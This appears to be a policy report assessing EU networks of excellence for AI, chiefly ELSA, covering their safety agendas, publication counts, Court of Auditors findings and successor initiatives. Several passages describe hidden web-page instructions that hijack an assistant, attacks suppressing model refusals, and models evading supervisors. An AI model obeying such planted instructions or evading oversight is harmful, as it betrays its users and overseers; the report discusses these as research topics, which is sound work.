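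Specialists who write these agendas often apply for the resulting grants. When ELSA published its agenda, it argued in a press release carried by idw that at least as much money should go into the security of AI as into its development. That may well be right, but ELSA's members stood to benefit. The Commission needs specialists to identify which problems are ready for research, but they tend to recommend the ones they already work on.

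### Safety in three agendas

The table shows how three of the agendas deal with the subjects most closely tied to general-purpose models. A dangerous capability is a skill, such as breaking into computer networks, that could cause serious harm. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop a system.

| Agenda | Alignment | Dangerous capabilities | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR, safety section of the 2022 draft | Not named | Not named | Not named |
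| ELSA, 2023 | Named, but not a priority | Misuse of language models by attackers | Human control required, mainly against opaque and complex systems |
| Joint agenda, 2024, in the Commission's summary | Not named | Not named | Not named |

TAILOR's roadmap was meant to define the foundations of trustworthy AI for 2022 to 2030. One purpose, according to its draft, was "influencing and providing guidelines for the European Commission in their future work programmes". Michela Milano and Marc Schoenauer were the roadmap's main authors, and more than 80 people discussed it at a workshop in February 2022, according to AI on Demand's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022).

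The safety section calls for testers to establish how often a system fails, how badly and in what circumstances, because a good average score on a benchmark reveals none of this. It also argues that academics could anticipate risks that companies miss, since companies plan over shorter periods, and gives language models as an example. This was perceptive for a text written before ChatGPT. But the problems it describes are attacks, accidents and data that change over time, all of which make a system do its job badly. It does not address how to deal with a capable system that pursues the wrong goal, although TAILOR's own handbook does.

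ELSA's agenda describes a network that "spearheads efforts in foundational safe and secure AI methodology research". It mentions alignment but sets aside the wider debate on the subject. It also questions one of the main alignment techniques, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. ELSA's researchers had found that attackers could still make models trained this way misbehave. The agenda cites a theoretical result that this kind of training cannot rule out every undesired behaviour, and compares the repairs after each new attack to a game of "Whack-A-Mole".

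ELSA's researchers also described a dilemma facing anyone who uses one AI model to supervise another. Suppose an assistant reads web pages for its user, and an attacker has hidden instructions in one of them. A second model could check each page first. If it is good at following instructions, it may obey the hidden ones itself. A simpler model is harder to hijack, but it may not recognise instructions written in code. They knew of no foolproof solution.

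On human oversight, ELSA wanted machines to remain "our servants and not our masters". The obstacles it listed were opaque models, their speed and scale, poor information about training data, and the number of companies involved in building a system. The list did not include models that resist correction. ELSA also considered openness essential, citing cryptography, where experts can find weaknesses in an algorithm once it is published. The comparison is limited because a published cipher still protects messages if its users keep their keys secret, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards by retraining it.

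ELSA planned to revise the agenda in 2025, according to Angelov, but the edition in the public archive Zenodo is version 1.0, from August 2023 (ELSA, 2023). A plan from 2023 is a poor guide to safety research on general-purpose models, which have changed greatly since then. ELIAS published its agenda, *ELIAS Pathways to Responsible and Sustainable AI* (Sebe, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025.

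The joint agenda had the broader purpose of "advancing the frontiers of AI, data and robotics research". According to the European Commission, the 2024 edition's nine challenges range from speeding up research with AI and robotics to building the technical foundations of trustworthy AI.

The new priority on safe and reliable foundation models includes compliance with regulation, which could indirectly bring in some of the missing subjects. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories that develop the most advanced models have to assess several specific risks, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks. Research on how to comply would therefore have to cover both. The networks wrote the priority before the code existed, so they can't be credited with adding these subjects.

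How the networks wrote their agendas helps explain the gaps. TAILOR sent its research leaders a questionnaire, got too few answers, and then collected ideas at workshops with its existing research groups. ELSA built its agenda on three reports, one from each of its research programmes. Both methods produce a good account of what the members already study, but are unlikely to turn up a subject that few of them work on, such as alignment.

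### ELSA's advice on the AI Act and cyber risk

ELSA gave direct advice in addition to its research agenda. Angelov lists an expert study on Article 50 of the AI Act, contributions to two workshops at the European AI Office, and a study with the organisation SaferAI.

Article 50's transparency rules require, among other things, that companies offering generative AI mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and that people who publish deepfakes disclose them. Companies could hide a signal (a watermark) in a picture, or attach a record of how they made it. However, an attacker may be able to remove a watermark by altering the picture slightly, and the attached record may disappear when someone takes a screenshot. The law requires the marking to be robust as far as this is technically feasible, so officials need experts to tell them what is feasible.

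ELSA had suitable researchers for this work because they studied both deepfakes and attacks that alter images. Angelov describes the result as an independent study of technical ways to implement Article 50, intended to inform a code of practice. He does not say who commissioned it or identify any part of a code that draws on it. The study concerns people who use AI to deceive others, so it is closer to AI4Media's work than to alignment or control.

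The workshops dealt with more severe risks. ELSA contributed to a panel on "Loss of Control" at a workshop held by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The workshop covered best practices for evaluating systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. At another workshop, an ELSA speaker discussed what the companies deploying these models had failed to learn from cybersecurity. ELSA had made a similar argument in its 2023 agenda.

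Here the AI Office hosted a talk and a panel discussion. The code for general-purpose models covers loss of control, but not necessarily because of ELSA, since someone at the Office must already have considered the risk important enough for a panel. The invitation shows that officials found ELSA's researchers worth hearing on a subject that ELSA's own agenda had largely left out.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, works on measuring and managing AI risks. Its joint study with ELSA examined "uplift", the extra help that AI gives an attacker. Researchers can measure this by giving two similar groups the same task and letting only one use AI. If, in groups of 100, 20 people broke into a test network without AI and 50 did so with it, the uplift would be 30 percentage points. To estimate the risk to society, researchers would also need to know how many people are likely to attempt such attacks and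 how much damage each attack would do.

This study comes closer to research on dangerous capabilities than any of ELSA's other advisory work. Regulators could use figures like these to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Angelov does not say who requested the study, what its results were or whether any rule relies on it.

### Did the advice depend on the networks?

ELSA's advice is good evidence that its researchers had expertise regulators could use. Giving advice was also part of the network's job, since the topic text on CORDIS included contributing to good practices as well as research. When the Commission extended ELSA in 2025, the network promised to support the implementation of the AI Act, according to a notice on the website of AImageLab, a research group at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia. Officials can also ask a network's coordinator for a specialist in watermarks,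 privacy law or malware instead of searching for each separately.

But institutions often choose individuals for their reputations. Heintz was advising the Commission as a member of its High-Level Expert Group before TAILOR began. ELISE reported on CORDIS that its innovation manager had joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Mario Fritz, who coordinates ELSA, had co-written an early paper on attacks that hide instructions in web pages, and the researchers had reported their findings to the affected companies. That work would have given the AI Office good reason to invite him even if he had not led a network.

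The talk and the panel are more convincingly explained by the individual experts than by the networks. Each took a few days of an expert's time, and professors regularly give that much unpaid. The joint agenda needed the networks because six of them had to agree on it, but the 2020 roadmap suggests that CLAIRE and ELLIS would have written something similar anyway.

ELSA's grant is more likely to have made a difference to the studies on Article 50 and cyber risk, because a study takes weeks or months of paid work, often by junior researchers. If the grant paid their salaries, the EU got policy research it might not have had otherwise, but if a separate client did, the network mainly helped by bringing the right people together. The grant ended in August 2026, so researchers who want to do more of this work now need another source of money.

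## What output figures and audits show about research capacity

The European Commission credits the four ICT-48 networks with close to 4,000 scientific publications. For ELSA, Angelov lists over 200 open-access publications, 80 per cent of them at top venues, along with over 60 software items and tools. A network that includes hundreds of established scientists can easily reach totals this large. Judging research capacity also requires knowing how much of the work the grants paid for and how much of it concerned safety.

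### What the headline figures count

The Commission does not explain how it counted the 4,000 publications. A paper with authors from two networks could count twice, and a "publication" could be anything from a journal article to a short workshop paper.

Earlier figures suggest a broad definition. After 18 months, TAILOR had just over 100 articles, according to CORDIS, and HumanE-AI-Net had 82 publications. At that pace, the two would have reached about 490 between them in four years, leaving some 3,500 for ELISE and AI4Media. They probably published faster than that later on, because projects publish more as they mature and the first 18 months fell during the pandemic. But to reach 1,000 each, they would have had to publish at least five times as fast for the remaining 30 months.

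ELISE may account for much of the total. It was built on ELLIS, whose fellows publish a great deal, and CORDIS reports that 145 new fellows joined after ELISE began. These were senior scientists who already had posts. If the Commission's figure includes everything the fellows published, it mostly reflects who belonged to the network. ELISE's second progress report counts fellows and doctoral applications but not publications.

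ELSA's output is easier to check because CORDIS lists the titles. Five of the 277 entries are duplicates, and the other 272 include a doctoral thesis, several technical reports and at least 16 workshop papers. Angelov does not define a "top venue", and a venue's prestige is a rough guide to a paper's importance. Mario Fritz's study of instructions hidden in web pages, one of ELSA's most influential papers, appeared at a workshop.

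"Software" can also mean different things, from a library that people maintain for years to the code that researchers release with a single paper. ELSA's list includes Secml-malware, which tests how easily attackers can fool programs that detect malicious Windows software. Angelov gives no user numbers for any of the 60 items.

Sources can disagree even on simple counts. CISPA reported more than 200 applicants and five winners for ELSA's first industry call, but ELSA's progress report on CORDIS lists 81 applications and six selected companies. Perhaps more than 200 companies registered, only 81 finished their applications, and one of the six winners dropped out. About one applicant in 13 succeeded by the progress report's figures, compared with about one in 40 by CISPA's.

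### How much of a paper the grants could pay for

The four ICT-48 networks received about EUR 48 million, or EUR 12,000 for each of the 4,000 publications. ELSA's median partner received EUR 72,000 a year, roughly the cost of one junior researcher with overheads and some travel. At that rate, EUR 12,000 pays for two months of a junior researcher's work.

Most AI papers have several authors and take much more than two months of one person's time. If a typical paper needs twelve months of one person's time, the grants could have covered only a sixth of the work, even if the networks had spent nothing on events, management or sub-grants. Other funders must have paid for most of it.

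The table shows the same calculation for other counts. The second row is based on the assumption that TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net spent their grants evenly over four years. The last row includes only ELSA's papers on safety, which are sorted by subject further below.

| Publications | Money (EUR million) | Number | EUR per publication | Months of a junior researcher's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT-48 networks, total | 48 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 2 |
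| TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net, first 18 months | 9 | 182 | 49,000 | 8 |
| ELSA, EU grant only | 7.4 | 272 | 27,000 | 5 |
| ELSA, with British and Swiss money | 9.9 | 272 | 36,000 | 6 |
| ELSA, safety papers only | 9.9 | 152 | 65,000 | 11 |

ELSA's budget could have paid for nearly a year's work on each of the 152 safety papers if it hadn't also had to cover management, benchmarks, events and EUR 720,000 in sub-grants. It is therefore possible that ELSA funded a substantial part of its own safety research, whereas the ICT-48 networks can't have funded most of their 4,000 publications.

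An average still doesn't show which papers would have existed anyway. A small sum can make a paper possible, for instance by paying for the visit during which two researchers come up with the idea. It can also lead to a network being credited for work that somebody else paid for, since EU grants require researchers to acknowledge the funding and networks have an incentive to report many papers.

The grant clearly contributed little to some of the papers on ELSA's list. The preprint numbers on CORDIS include the month of release, and at least eleven of the papers were public before ELSA started in September 2022. ELSA can't have contributed to *ML-Doctor*, a study of attacks that extract information from trained models, because the paper had been online since February 2021 and appeared at a conference in August 2022.

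### How often partners wrote papers together

The number of joint papers is a better measure of how well a network connects laboratories than the total number of papers. Of TAILOR's first 100 or so articles, about 14 had authors from two or more partners. The rest, about six in seven, involved only one of the 54 partners, although some may have had co-authors outside the network.

On the same assumption of even spending, TAILOR's first 18 months cost about EUR 4.5 million, or about EUR 320,000 per joint paper. That overstates the cost of a paper, because the money also funded training, workshops and a research roadmap. Joint papers also take time to appear, and the partners could not meet in person. The share of joint papers may well have risen later, but the Commission's public summary of the networks gives only the total number of publications. The summary could have included more detail,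 since ELISE's list of deliverables on CORDIS includes a final report with statistics on joint projects.

CORDIS lists author names for ELSA's papers but not affiliations, so there is no quick way to calculate a comparable share. Two examples show why a collaboration's history matters.

*Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* was written by document specialists from the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona, privacy researchers from Helsinki, Fritz at CISPA and staff of the French company Yooz. It appeared in December 2023, after ELSA had made confidential documents one of its use cases. These groups have very different specialities, so the network probably brought them together.

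Tobias Lorenz, the CISPA doctoral student who spent time at Oxford, has written three papers on certification with Fritz and Oxford's Marta Kwiatkowska. Both institutions are ELSA partners, but the network did not start this collaboration, since the first paper was online in August 2021, a year before ELSA began. ELSA may have helped the collaboration continue.

### What ELSA's 272 titles are about

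The table sorts ELSA's publications into subjects based on their titles. Robustness and security includes certification, uncertainty estimates, malware and deepfakes. Privacy includes federated learning, and oversight includes explanations of a model's decisions. Privacy and oversight form a single strand of safety research but have separate rows here. The alignment and control row is deliberately broad and includes attacks in which an outsider hijacks a language model.

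| Subject | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security | 88 | 32 |
| Privacy | 28 | 10 |
| Human oversight | 25 | 9 |
| Alignment and control of general-purpose models | 11 | 4 |
| Fairness, law and trustworthy AI in general | 22 | 8 |
| Other subjects | 98 | 36 |

Just over half of the papers (152) are in the first four rows, which count as safety research. Titles can mislead, and someone else might move twenty or thirty papers to a different row, but robustness and security would probably still be by far the largest of these four subjects, and alignment and control the smallest.

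The other subjects vary widely and include identifying ivory, bidding in auctions, and working out which part of the Earth an astronaut had photographed. About a dozen papers deal with building language models or training them more efficiently, roughly as many as deal with aligning or controlling them. Martin Jaggi of EPFL is an author on most of the building and training papers. EPFL received no EU money from ELSA, so the list partly reflects what ELSA's members were publishing anyway.

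Seven of the eleven papers on alignment and control have the same two authors, Fritz and Sahar Abdelnabi. Besides the study of hidden instructions and the 2024 language-model contest, they cover:

- whether language models can tell instructions from data
- how to detect that a model has drifted from the task its user set
- how models negotiate with one another, including when one of them is malicious
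- the risks of "open-ended" systems, which keep producing new behaviour
- representation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal activity

The other four came from elsewhere in the network. A team at ETH Zurich worked on safety constraints for language models, and Italian researchers studied how attackers can suppress a model's refusals. Another Italian-led paper covered how to make models that handle images and text detect unsafe content. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, whose many authors include Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, examined systems that act with less and less human direction.

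Nine of the eleven came out in 2024 or later, which shows that ELSA's researchers moved towards general-purpose models after their 2023 agenda had set alignment aside. Most of this shift happened in one group, so any lasting capacity in this strand depends heavily on whether that group continues the work.

### The 2009 audit of the earlier networks

The European Court of Auditors tested whether networks of excellence last by examining those of the Sixth Framework Programme. The EU had funded 167 of them for EUR 1.2 billion. On average, each had about 30 partners and received EUR 7 million.

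The auditors studied these networks together with "integrated projects", large research projects with specific scientific goals. They visited 36 coordinators and participants from 14 projects, eight of them networks, and spoke with 60 researchers. They also surveyed 387 organisations and analysed 399 reviews by independent experts, including reviews of 101 networks.

Every coordinator in the survey was satisfied with the networks' research collaboration, as were 92 per cent of the other participants. Experts rated all 399 projects excellent at selection. However, they later judged the quality of 174 to be no better than "acceptable", though only six were unsatisfactory.

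None of the audited networks had achieved research activities and partnerships that could continue without public support. The Court gave several reasons:

- Most partners committed only a small part of their research capacity.
- They did not let the network decide how to use their resources.
- In most cases, the leading scientists named at the start did not take part as planned.
- Even the maximum of five years was too short, and the Commission had shortened five of the eight networks during negotiations.

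One information technology network built a web portal and started a school, then won a second grant. Its partners told the auditors that they could not continue the joint activities once the funding ended. Satisfaction with a network is therefore poor evidence that it will last.

The Court also looked at additionality. Under the rules of the time, many public bodies were supposed to match the EU's contribution with their own resources. In 12 of the 14 projects, the auditors found cases where these resources were 30 to 80 per cent lower than the costs the EU had reimbursed. They warned that EU money might be replacing what participants would have spent themselves. The AI networks did not have to provide matching money, so this shortfall could not arise in their case.

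The Commission rejected the harshest conclusion, replying that several networks had become self-sustaining and that it might be too soon for a final verdict. It also pointed out that networks in information technology, the field closest to AI, tended to do better than others. Expert reviews found full restructuring and integration in 59 of the 101 networks, which the Court described as "less than two thirds" and the Commission as "almost two thirds".

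That figure describes what partners did while they had a grant, so it can't show whether they carried on afterwards. A 2008 study for the Commission itself also supported the Court on this point, finding that only a minority of networks were moving convincingly towards independence. The auditors visited only eight of the 167 networks, and some of the others probably did survive. Still, the evidence was strong enough to show that a new round of networks in 2020 needed a better plan for what would happen after the grant.

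### The 2024 audit of EU spending on AI

In May 2024 the Court published a much broader audit, *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition*. It covered the EU's AI plans and regulatory reforms from 2018 to 2023, its support for companies using AI, and the research it had funded (Pingen, 2024, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*). The Commission had aimed to spend EUR 1.5 billion on AI in 2018 to 2020 and EUR 1 billion a year after that (European Court of Auditors, 2024). The ICT-48 grants were about 3 per cent of the 2018 to 2020 target, so the audit's conclusions apply to the networks only indirectly.

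The auditors found that the Commission had increased its spending on AI research but had no overview of the results. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that they also criticised a lack of checks on projects after they had ended. This finding is the most relevant to lasting capacity because, without such checks, nobody knows whether a project's safety group or software still exists two years later.

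The Court had already complained in 2009 that the framework programme lacked measurable objectives and performance indicators. The Commission disagreed, arguing that its programmes had always had a sound logic and that research results are too uncertain for strict targets.

The European Commission was more receptive in 2024, when it welcomed the new report, which recommended closer monitoring of AI research funding and more attention to how people use the results (European Commission, 2024). The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed that measurable targets were needed but did not want them to create extra work for researchers. A survey of former partners would add little work. It could ask how many people worked on safety before, during and after the grant, and who pays them now.

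The Commission's evaluations of Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe are too broad to fill this gap. They cover tens of thousands of grants in fields from medicine to farming. The five lighthouse networks received about 0.05 per cent of Horizon Europe's budget, so the programme's overall results do not show whether the networks succeeded.

### Was the money spread too thin?

Networks like these are usually criticised for giving each partner too little to build anything, and the figures support this criticism. TAILOR had about EUR 12 million for 54 partners, or EUR 222,000 each. Over four years, that is EUR 56,000 a year, less than the cost of one junior researcher. The average partner in the networks the Court criticised in 2009 had received about EUR 233,000, before allowing for inflation. Across all nine networks, the Commission's figures of EUR 100 million and 1,000 researchers work out at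 EUR 100,000 per researcher for the whole period.

Small shares also affect behaviour, because a laboratory with a budget of several million euros will not change its research plans for EUR 56,000 a year. It will probably report whichever of its existing work best fits the network. This would explain why partners committed little of their capacity, as the Court found, and why many ELSA papers have nothing to do with safety.

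The reply is that the networks were meant to connect laboratories, not to replace their other funding. National governments and universities already paid the professors, and the Commission wanted to stop those professors from working in isolation. A wide network with small shares makes sense for that purpose, because a travel grant of EUR 2,500 can connect two groups that already have salaries and computers. On this view, dividing the grant by the number of partners doesn't measure whether the networks achieved their purpose.

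This is a good defence of the design, but if the networks only connected laboratories that others funded, they can't take credit for all 4,000 publications. They should be judged by joint papers, new collaborations and researchers who changed subject. TAILOR's early share of joint papers was low. TAILOR had also promised more than connections, since one of its goals was "a sustainable research capacity in Trustworthy AI which has critical mass".

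The case for larger shares is stronger in safety than in AI as a whole. Connecting laboratories works when each already has people working on the subject. Europe had plenty of specialists in robustness and privacy but, judging by ELSA's list, the network's members had far fewer in alignment and control.

Most of ELSA's papers in that strand came from CISPA, which had by far the largest allotment. This fits the idea that concentrating money builds capacity, but CISPA also had core funding from the German government, and Fritz was already working on the subject within months of ELSA's start.

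If ELSA had divided its EU grant equally among five laboratories, each would have received about EUR 1.5 million, enough to employ five junior researchers for four years. Groups of that size can train one another's students and apply for further grants together. But 14 of the 19 recipients would have received nothing, and the work on confidential documents, which needed specialists from several countries, might never have happened.

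## What continued after the grants ended

EU funding stopped for the four ICT-48 networks in August 2024 and for ELSA in August 2026. ELLIS, which predates all the grants, has kept growing. The Commission has selected a consortium for a successor network but did not make safety one of the network's themes.

### What the ICT-48 networks left behind

ELISE's grant had paid for workshops, travel, policy work and cooperation with companies. According to ELLIS, the network also produced a research agenda, last updated in May 2023, and a catalogue of nearly 100 AI research centres, which its partner Spinverse expanded in 2024. Both documents can stay online, but they go out of date unless somebody has time to revise them.

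The Knowledge 4 All Foundation, the charity that remained after the earlier EU network PASCAL ended, later became a partner in ELISE. An organisation that outlives its network may therefore still depend on EU grants, so it matters who funds it now.

Some of the research from TAILOR and AI4Media continued because individual groups, such as the Leuven group that works on shields, found other funders. One of AI4Media's image detectors appears to have moved to vera.ai, but that project ended in 2025. HumanE-AI-Net stored the results of its microprojects on the AI-on-demand platform.

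The Commission still expects researchers to use that EU-funded platform. In the topic text in CORDIS's *Apply AI*, it tells applicants for a 2026 network grant to share their results through the platform's tools. The platform makes other people's work easier to find, including any safety tools they upload, but it is not a research group.

AIDA, the doctoral academy, needs little money for its basic work because its member universities employ the lecturers and enrol the students. Exchange visits are harder to continue without a grant. CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, is also made up of laboratories that pay their own researchers. Both cover all of AI, so how much safety research they support depends on what their members choose to study.

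### ELLIS and the ELIAS Alliance

ELLIS has 43 sites in 16 countries and 16 research programmes, according to ELLIS Unit Graz's *About ELLIS*. It had set up only 17 units when the first EU networks started. A new unit in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia began its joint work on 16 October 2026, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *ELLIS Unit NRW Scientific Kick-off* (2026). The supercomputing centre is a member, so the unit links existing institutes.

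ELLIS also chose 160 new fellows and scholars for 2025–2026. Fellows have more than ten years of research experience, and scholars are at an earlier stage. Both must already belong to an ELLIS unit or programme. The title is a form of recognition, and the researcher's university or institute continues to employ and pay them.

ELLIS members' posts don't depend on any one grant. This makes the network durable, but it also means that ELLIS has little power to make its members work on safety. Its doctoral programme recruited again in 2026, but a student who wants to work on safety still needs a supervisor with money for the position.

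ELLIS has relied on temporary funds from ELISE and ELSA for some of its students' travel. ELIAS, the network on sustainable AI, now has a mobility programme too. If a travel fund ends and nothing replaces it, students at well-funded laboratories will probably still go abroad, but those at poorer ones may not.

ELIAS has also set up an ELIAS Alliance, with local "nodes". ELIAS and ELLIS share some leaders. Nicu Sebe, for example, coordinates ELIAS and directs the ELLIS unit in Trento. The two organisations will hold a winter school in Brunico, in the Italian Alps, from 25 to 29 January 2027. According to ELIAS, the school will concentrate on systems that handle several kinds of data, with a focus on foundation models, robotics and sustainability.

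Safety is not among the school's announced themes, though a speaker could still cover it. The four organisers work at the University of Trento, the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento. An alliance run by people employed at institutions like these could outlast the ELIAS grant, but it would probably focus on the same topics as ELIAS, and safety has been a minor one.

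### ELSA's extra year

The Commission announced in June 2025 that ELSA could continue for another twelve months, until 31 August 2026. CISPA reported that the extension was meant to sustain the benchmarks platform, the calls for companies, the mobility fund, and research on the use cases. It would also let members continue to advise the AI Office.

ELSA's research and advice continued, but the extra year does not seem to have led to a third call for companies. The network had already supported twelve companies by June 2025, and in April 2026 Angelov still counted only two calls. This would make sense if the extension came with no extra money.

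ELSA then admitted new members. ELLIS's *ELSA Expands* gives the number as fifteen in its headline but lists fourteen institutions. These belong to ten ELLIS units, including an associate unit in Lviv. Four of the institutions are in Lisbon, and the others are in Prague, Alicante, Jena, Graz, Warsaw, Linz, Vienna, Lviv and Freiburg.

The expansion gave ELSA its first members in Austria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine. It also brought in two former partners of ELISE, the Czech Technical University and Johannes Kepler University Linz. The Linz university had written ELISE's report on certification, so it brought ELSA relevant experience gained partly through another EU network.

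The newcomers joined with at most about a year of the grant left, which is too short for a doctorate, and ELLIS's announcement mentions no money for new posts. Every newcomer already belonged to an ELLIS unit, so the expansion mainly gave them a second affiliation. It could still lead to joint papers or a place in a future grant application.

In April 2026, Angelov's plans for ELSA included a final general assembly, a summer school on trustworthy AI in drug discovery, hackathons on AI and cybersecurity, and a doctoral track for students who want to found companies. He did not name a new funder for the website or the benchmarks platform. Keeping a website online costs little, but maintaining a benchmark costs more because someone has to check submissions, fix the software and add new test data.

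CISPA would be a natural host for the platform, since it coordinated ELSA and has permanent funding. It also coordinates the ELLIS Lighthouse Committee, which links ELLIS to the EU networks built on it. The committee gives ELSA's former members a way to stay in touch, but it does not fund software maintenance.

### Which follow-on projects won funding

ELSA's members looked for funding from several sources before their grant ended. The table shows where these efforts stood in April 2026, as Angelov described them. A dash means he did not give the subject.

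| Follow-on | Funder | State in April 2026 | Is safety the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIOT | Horizon Europe | Selected | No, though safety may be part of it |
| ELLE | Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's programme for training and mobility | In negotiations | – |
| Application to HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-07 | Horizon Europe | Under review | – |
| Application to the German research ministry | Germany | In preparation | – |
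| European frontier AI initiative | Governments and private investors | Planned | Partly, through its aim of more reliable models |

ELLIOT, the project on open foundation models, is the clearest success. It should give ELSA's researchers general-purpose models whose training they can examine, which the network's six use cases lacked. But the project's main task is to build the models, so the safety work will have to compete with that task if money or time runs short.

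ELLE was probably close to being funded as well, because the EU normally negotiates a grant only after selecting the proposal. Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants can pay researchers' salaries, so they are more useful for building capacity than a travel fund. Whether ELLE adds to safety research depends on what those researchers study.

Angelov also lists roles on the advisory boards of two national centres that work on subjects much closer to ELSA's. One is a multidisciplinary centre for the cyber-resilience of AI systems, backed by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. The other is SequoIA, a French cluster on security and confidence in AI. He presents these links as part of a "bootstrapping effect", meaning that ELSA helped other efforts get started. A seat on an advisory board is weak evidence for that, since the Swedish and French funders could have set up their centres without ELSA.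 The two centres do show that national funders are paying for research on AI security after the EU grant ended.

### The frontier laboratory

The largest project on Angelov's list has since changed considerably. France, Germany and the Commission first planned it as the European Frontier AI Initiative, a publicly and privately funded non-profit that would launch in early 2026. According to *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the project's founders wanted models that were more capable, but also "more reliable" and "more aligned with our values".

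The think tank CFG supported the plan but asked for a narrower mission centred on interpretability, robustness and human agency. This mission is close to ELSA's programme, without privacy. CFG argued that public administrations and industry will get the most from systems they can understand and control. It also thought that a non-profit laboratory would be under less pressure to release models early, and could do security-sensitive work that a loose network of universities can't.

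On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) together with the Commission, according to a statement from the French president's office (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). EFAI is probably the earlier initiative under a new name, since France, Germany and the Commission are behind both and the designs are very similar.

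Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of EUR 800 million over five years, in addition to public computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over EUR 1 billion and gives the second quarter of 2027 as the laboratory's expected start. That is about a year later than first planned. The two figures may differ because the larger one includes the value of the computing time.

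On this scale, safety research could receive far more money than the networks gave it. One per cent of the private commitments would be EUR 8 million, slightly more than ELSA's whole EU grant. A laboratory that trains general-purpose models also has to do some alignment work, because its models must follow instructions before anyone can use them.

Making a model obedient enough to be useful is only part of alignment, and it does little to control a model that tries to evade its supervisors. The sponsors present EFAI mainly as a way to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies. Private investment of EUR 160 million a year is modest for this field. CFG cited estimates that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, so EFAI will rely heavily on public computing. Under that pressure, its managers could easily treat safety as a cost.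 CFG's proposed mission would protect safety research better than a general promise of reliability.

### The RAISE grant for basic AI research

The nearest successor to the networks of excellence is part of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched the pilot of this virtual institute in November 2025 with EUR 107 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025). RAISE supports both the use of AI in other sciences and research on AI itself, which the Commission calls "Science for AI".

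RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Its funding comes from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, an EU programme for putting digital technology to use. In October the Commission added pledges of in-kind support, such as computing capacity and access to models. The first contributors included Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

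For "Science for AI", the Commission offered EUR 17 million to a single consortium. *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, from gov.si, summarises another RAISE call, which refers to the future winner as a network of excellence. The new network therefore keeps the old name and much of the old design, including joint doctoral supervision and a common research agenda, but its EU grant is more than twice the size of ELSA's.

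Ideal-ist's *Apply AI* reproduces both the topic text and the results. The comparison with the 2021 topic that created ELSA shows how the Commission's priorities had moved:

| | 2021 topic for ELSA | 2026 topic for "Science for AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Money offered | EUR 9 million | EUR 17 million |
| Research subject | Safe and secure AI, with three suggested areas | Fundamental AI research, for the applicants to define |
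| Technology level at the end | 4 or 5 | 4 |
| Proposals | 2 | 4, of which 2 passed the formal checks |
| Winner | ELSA | Not named in the evaluation results |

In the 2026 text, the Commission asked for a five-year agenda "towards the next frontier in AI", with explicit targets. The text does not contain the words "safety", "security" or "trustworthy". To protect European ownership, the Commission can object if a member wants to transfer a result or grant an exclusive licence, for up to four years after the project ends. It set no comparable condition on research into the harm that such results might cause.

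The Commission also changed the criteria for members, seeking institutes with a legal structure, dedicated facilities and a significant number of AI research teams. These requirements should partly prevent funding from being spread too thinly, which weakened the earlier networks. If ten institutes shared the EUR 17 million equally, each would get EUR 1.7 million, almost eight times the median allotment in ELSA. Smaller laboratories can apply to collaborate during the first year, but the topic text does not guarantee them a share of the grant.

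Competition for the money was weak. Of the four proposals, one was inadmissible and one ineligible. The other two passed the quality threshold, and each was for about EUR 17 million, so the Commission selected one and put the other on a reserve list. The funding threshold was 12.5 points out of 15, a score that would not have been enough for a grant in nine of the call's other eleven topics. Different experts judged each topic, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The evaluators had two eligible bids for a Europe-wide network, the same number as when they chose ELSA.

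Ideal-ist estimates that the parties will sign the grant agreement by about 15 December 2026. Until they do, the reserve proposal could still replace the winner.

RAISE has a working group on trustworthy AI. RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* lists the group's subjects as openness, integrity and reproducibility in research, along with privacy, explainability and legal questions. Scientists who use AI to analyse data need advice on these subjects. The group's work overlaps with the second strand of safety research, on privacy and oversight, but it aims to keep science reliable rather than to make general-purpose models safe.

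### Did ELLIS take over, or did the safety programme lapse?

On one reading, ELLIS has taken over the work. ELSA grew out of ELLIS, drew all its new members from it and used its doctoral programme. The researchers still have their jobs, and they can find collaborators and students through ELLIS without an EU safety grant. On this view, ELSA strengthened a permanent community for a time, and the end of the grant matters much less than the community's survival.

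The other reading is that the EU's dedicated network for safety ended in August 2026 and has no replacement. ELLIS promotes machine learning in general, ELLIOT builds models, and EFAI's main purpose is independence from foreign companies. All three may support safety research, but none has to make it the priority. A researcher who wants to move into safety no longer has a European network funded specifically for it.

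Even with a dedicated grant, only a little over half of ELSA's papers dealt with safety, and few of those concerned alignment or control. The Commission can also fund safety through ordinary projects, as it did with the neighbouring topic in 2021. Losing the network therefore matters less than losing all EU funding for safety would.

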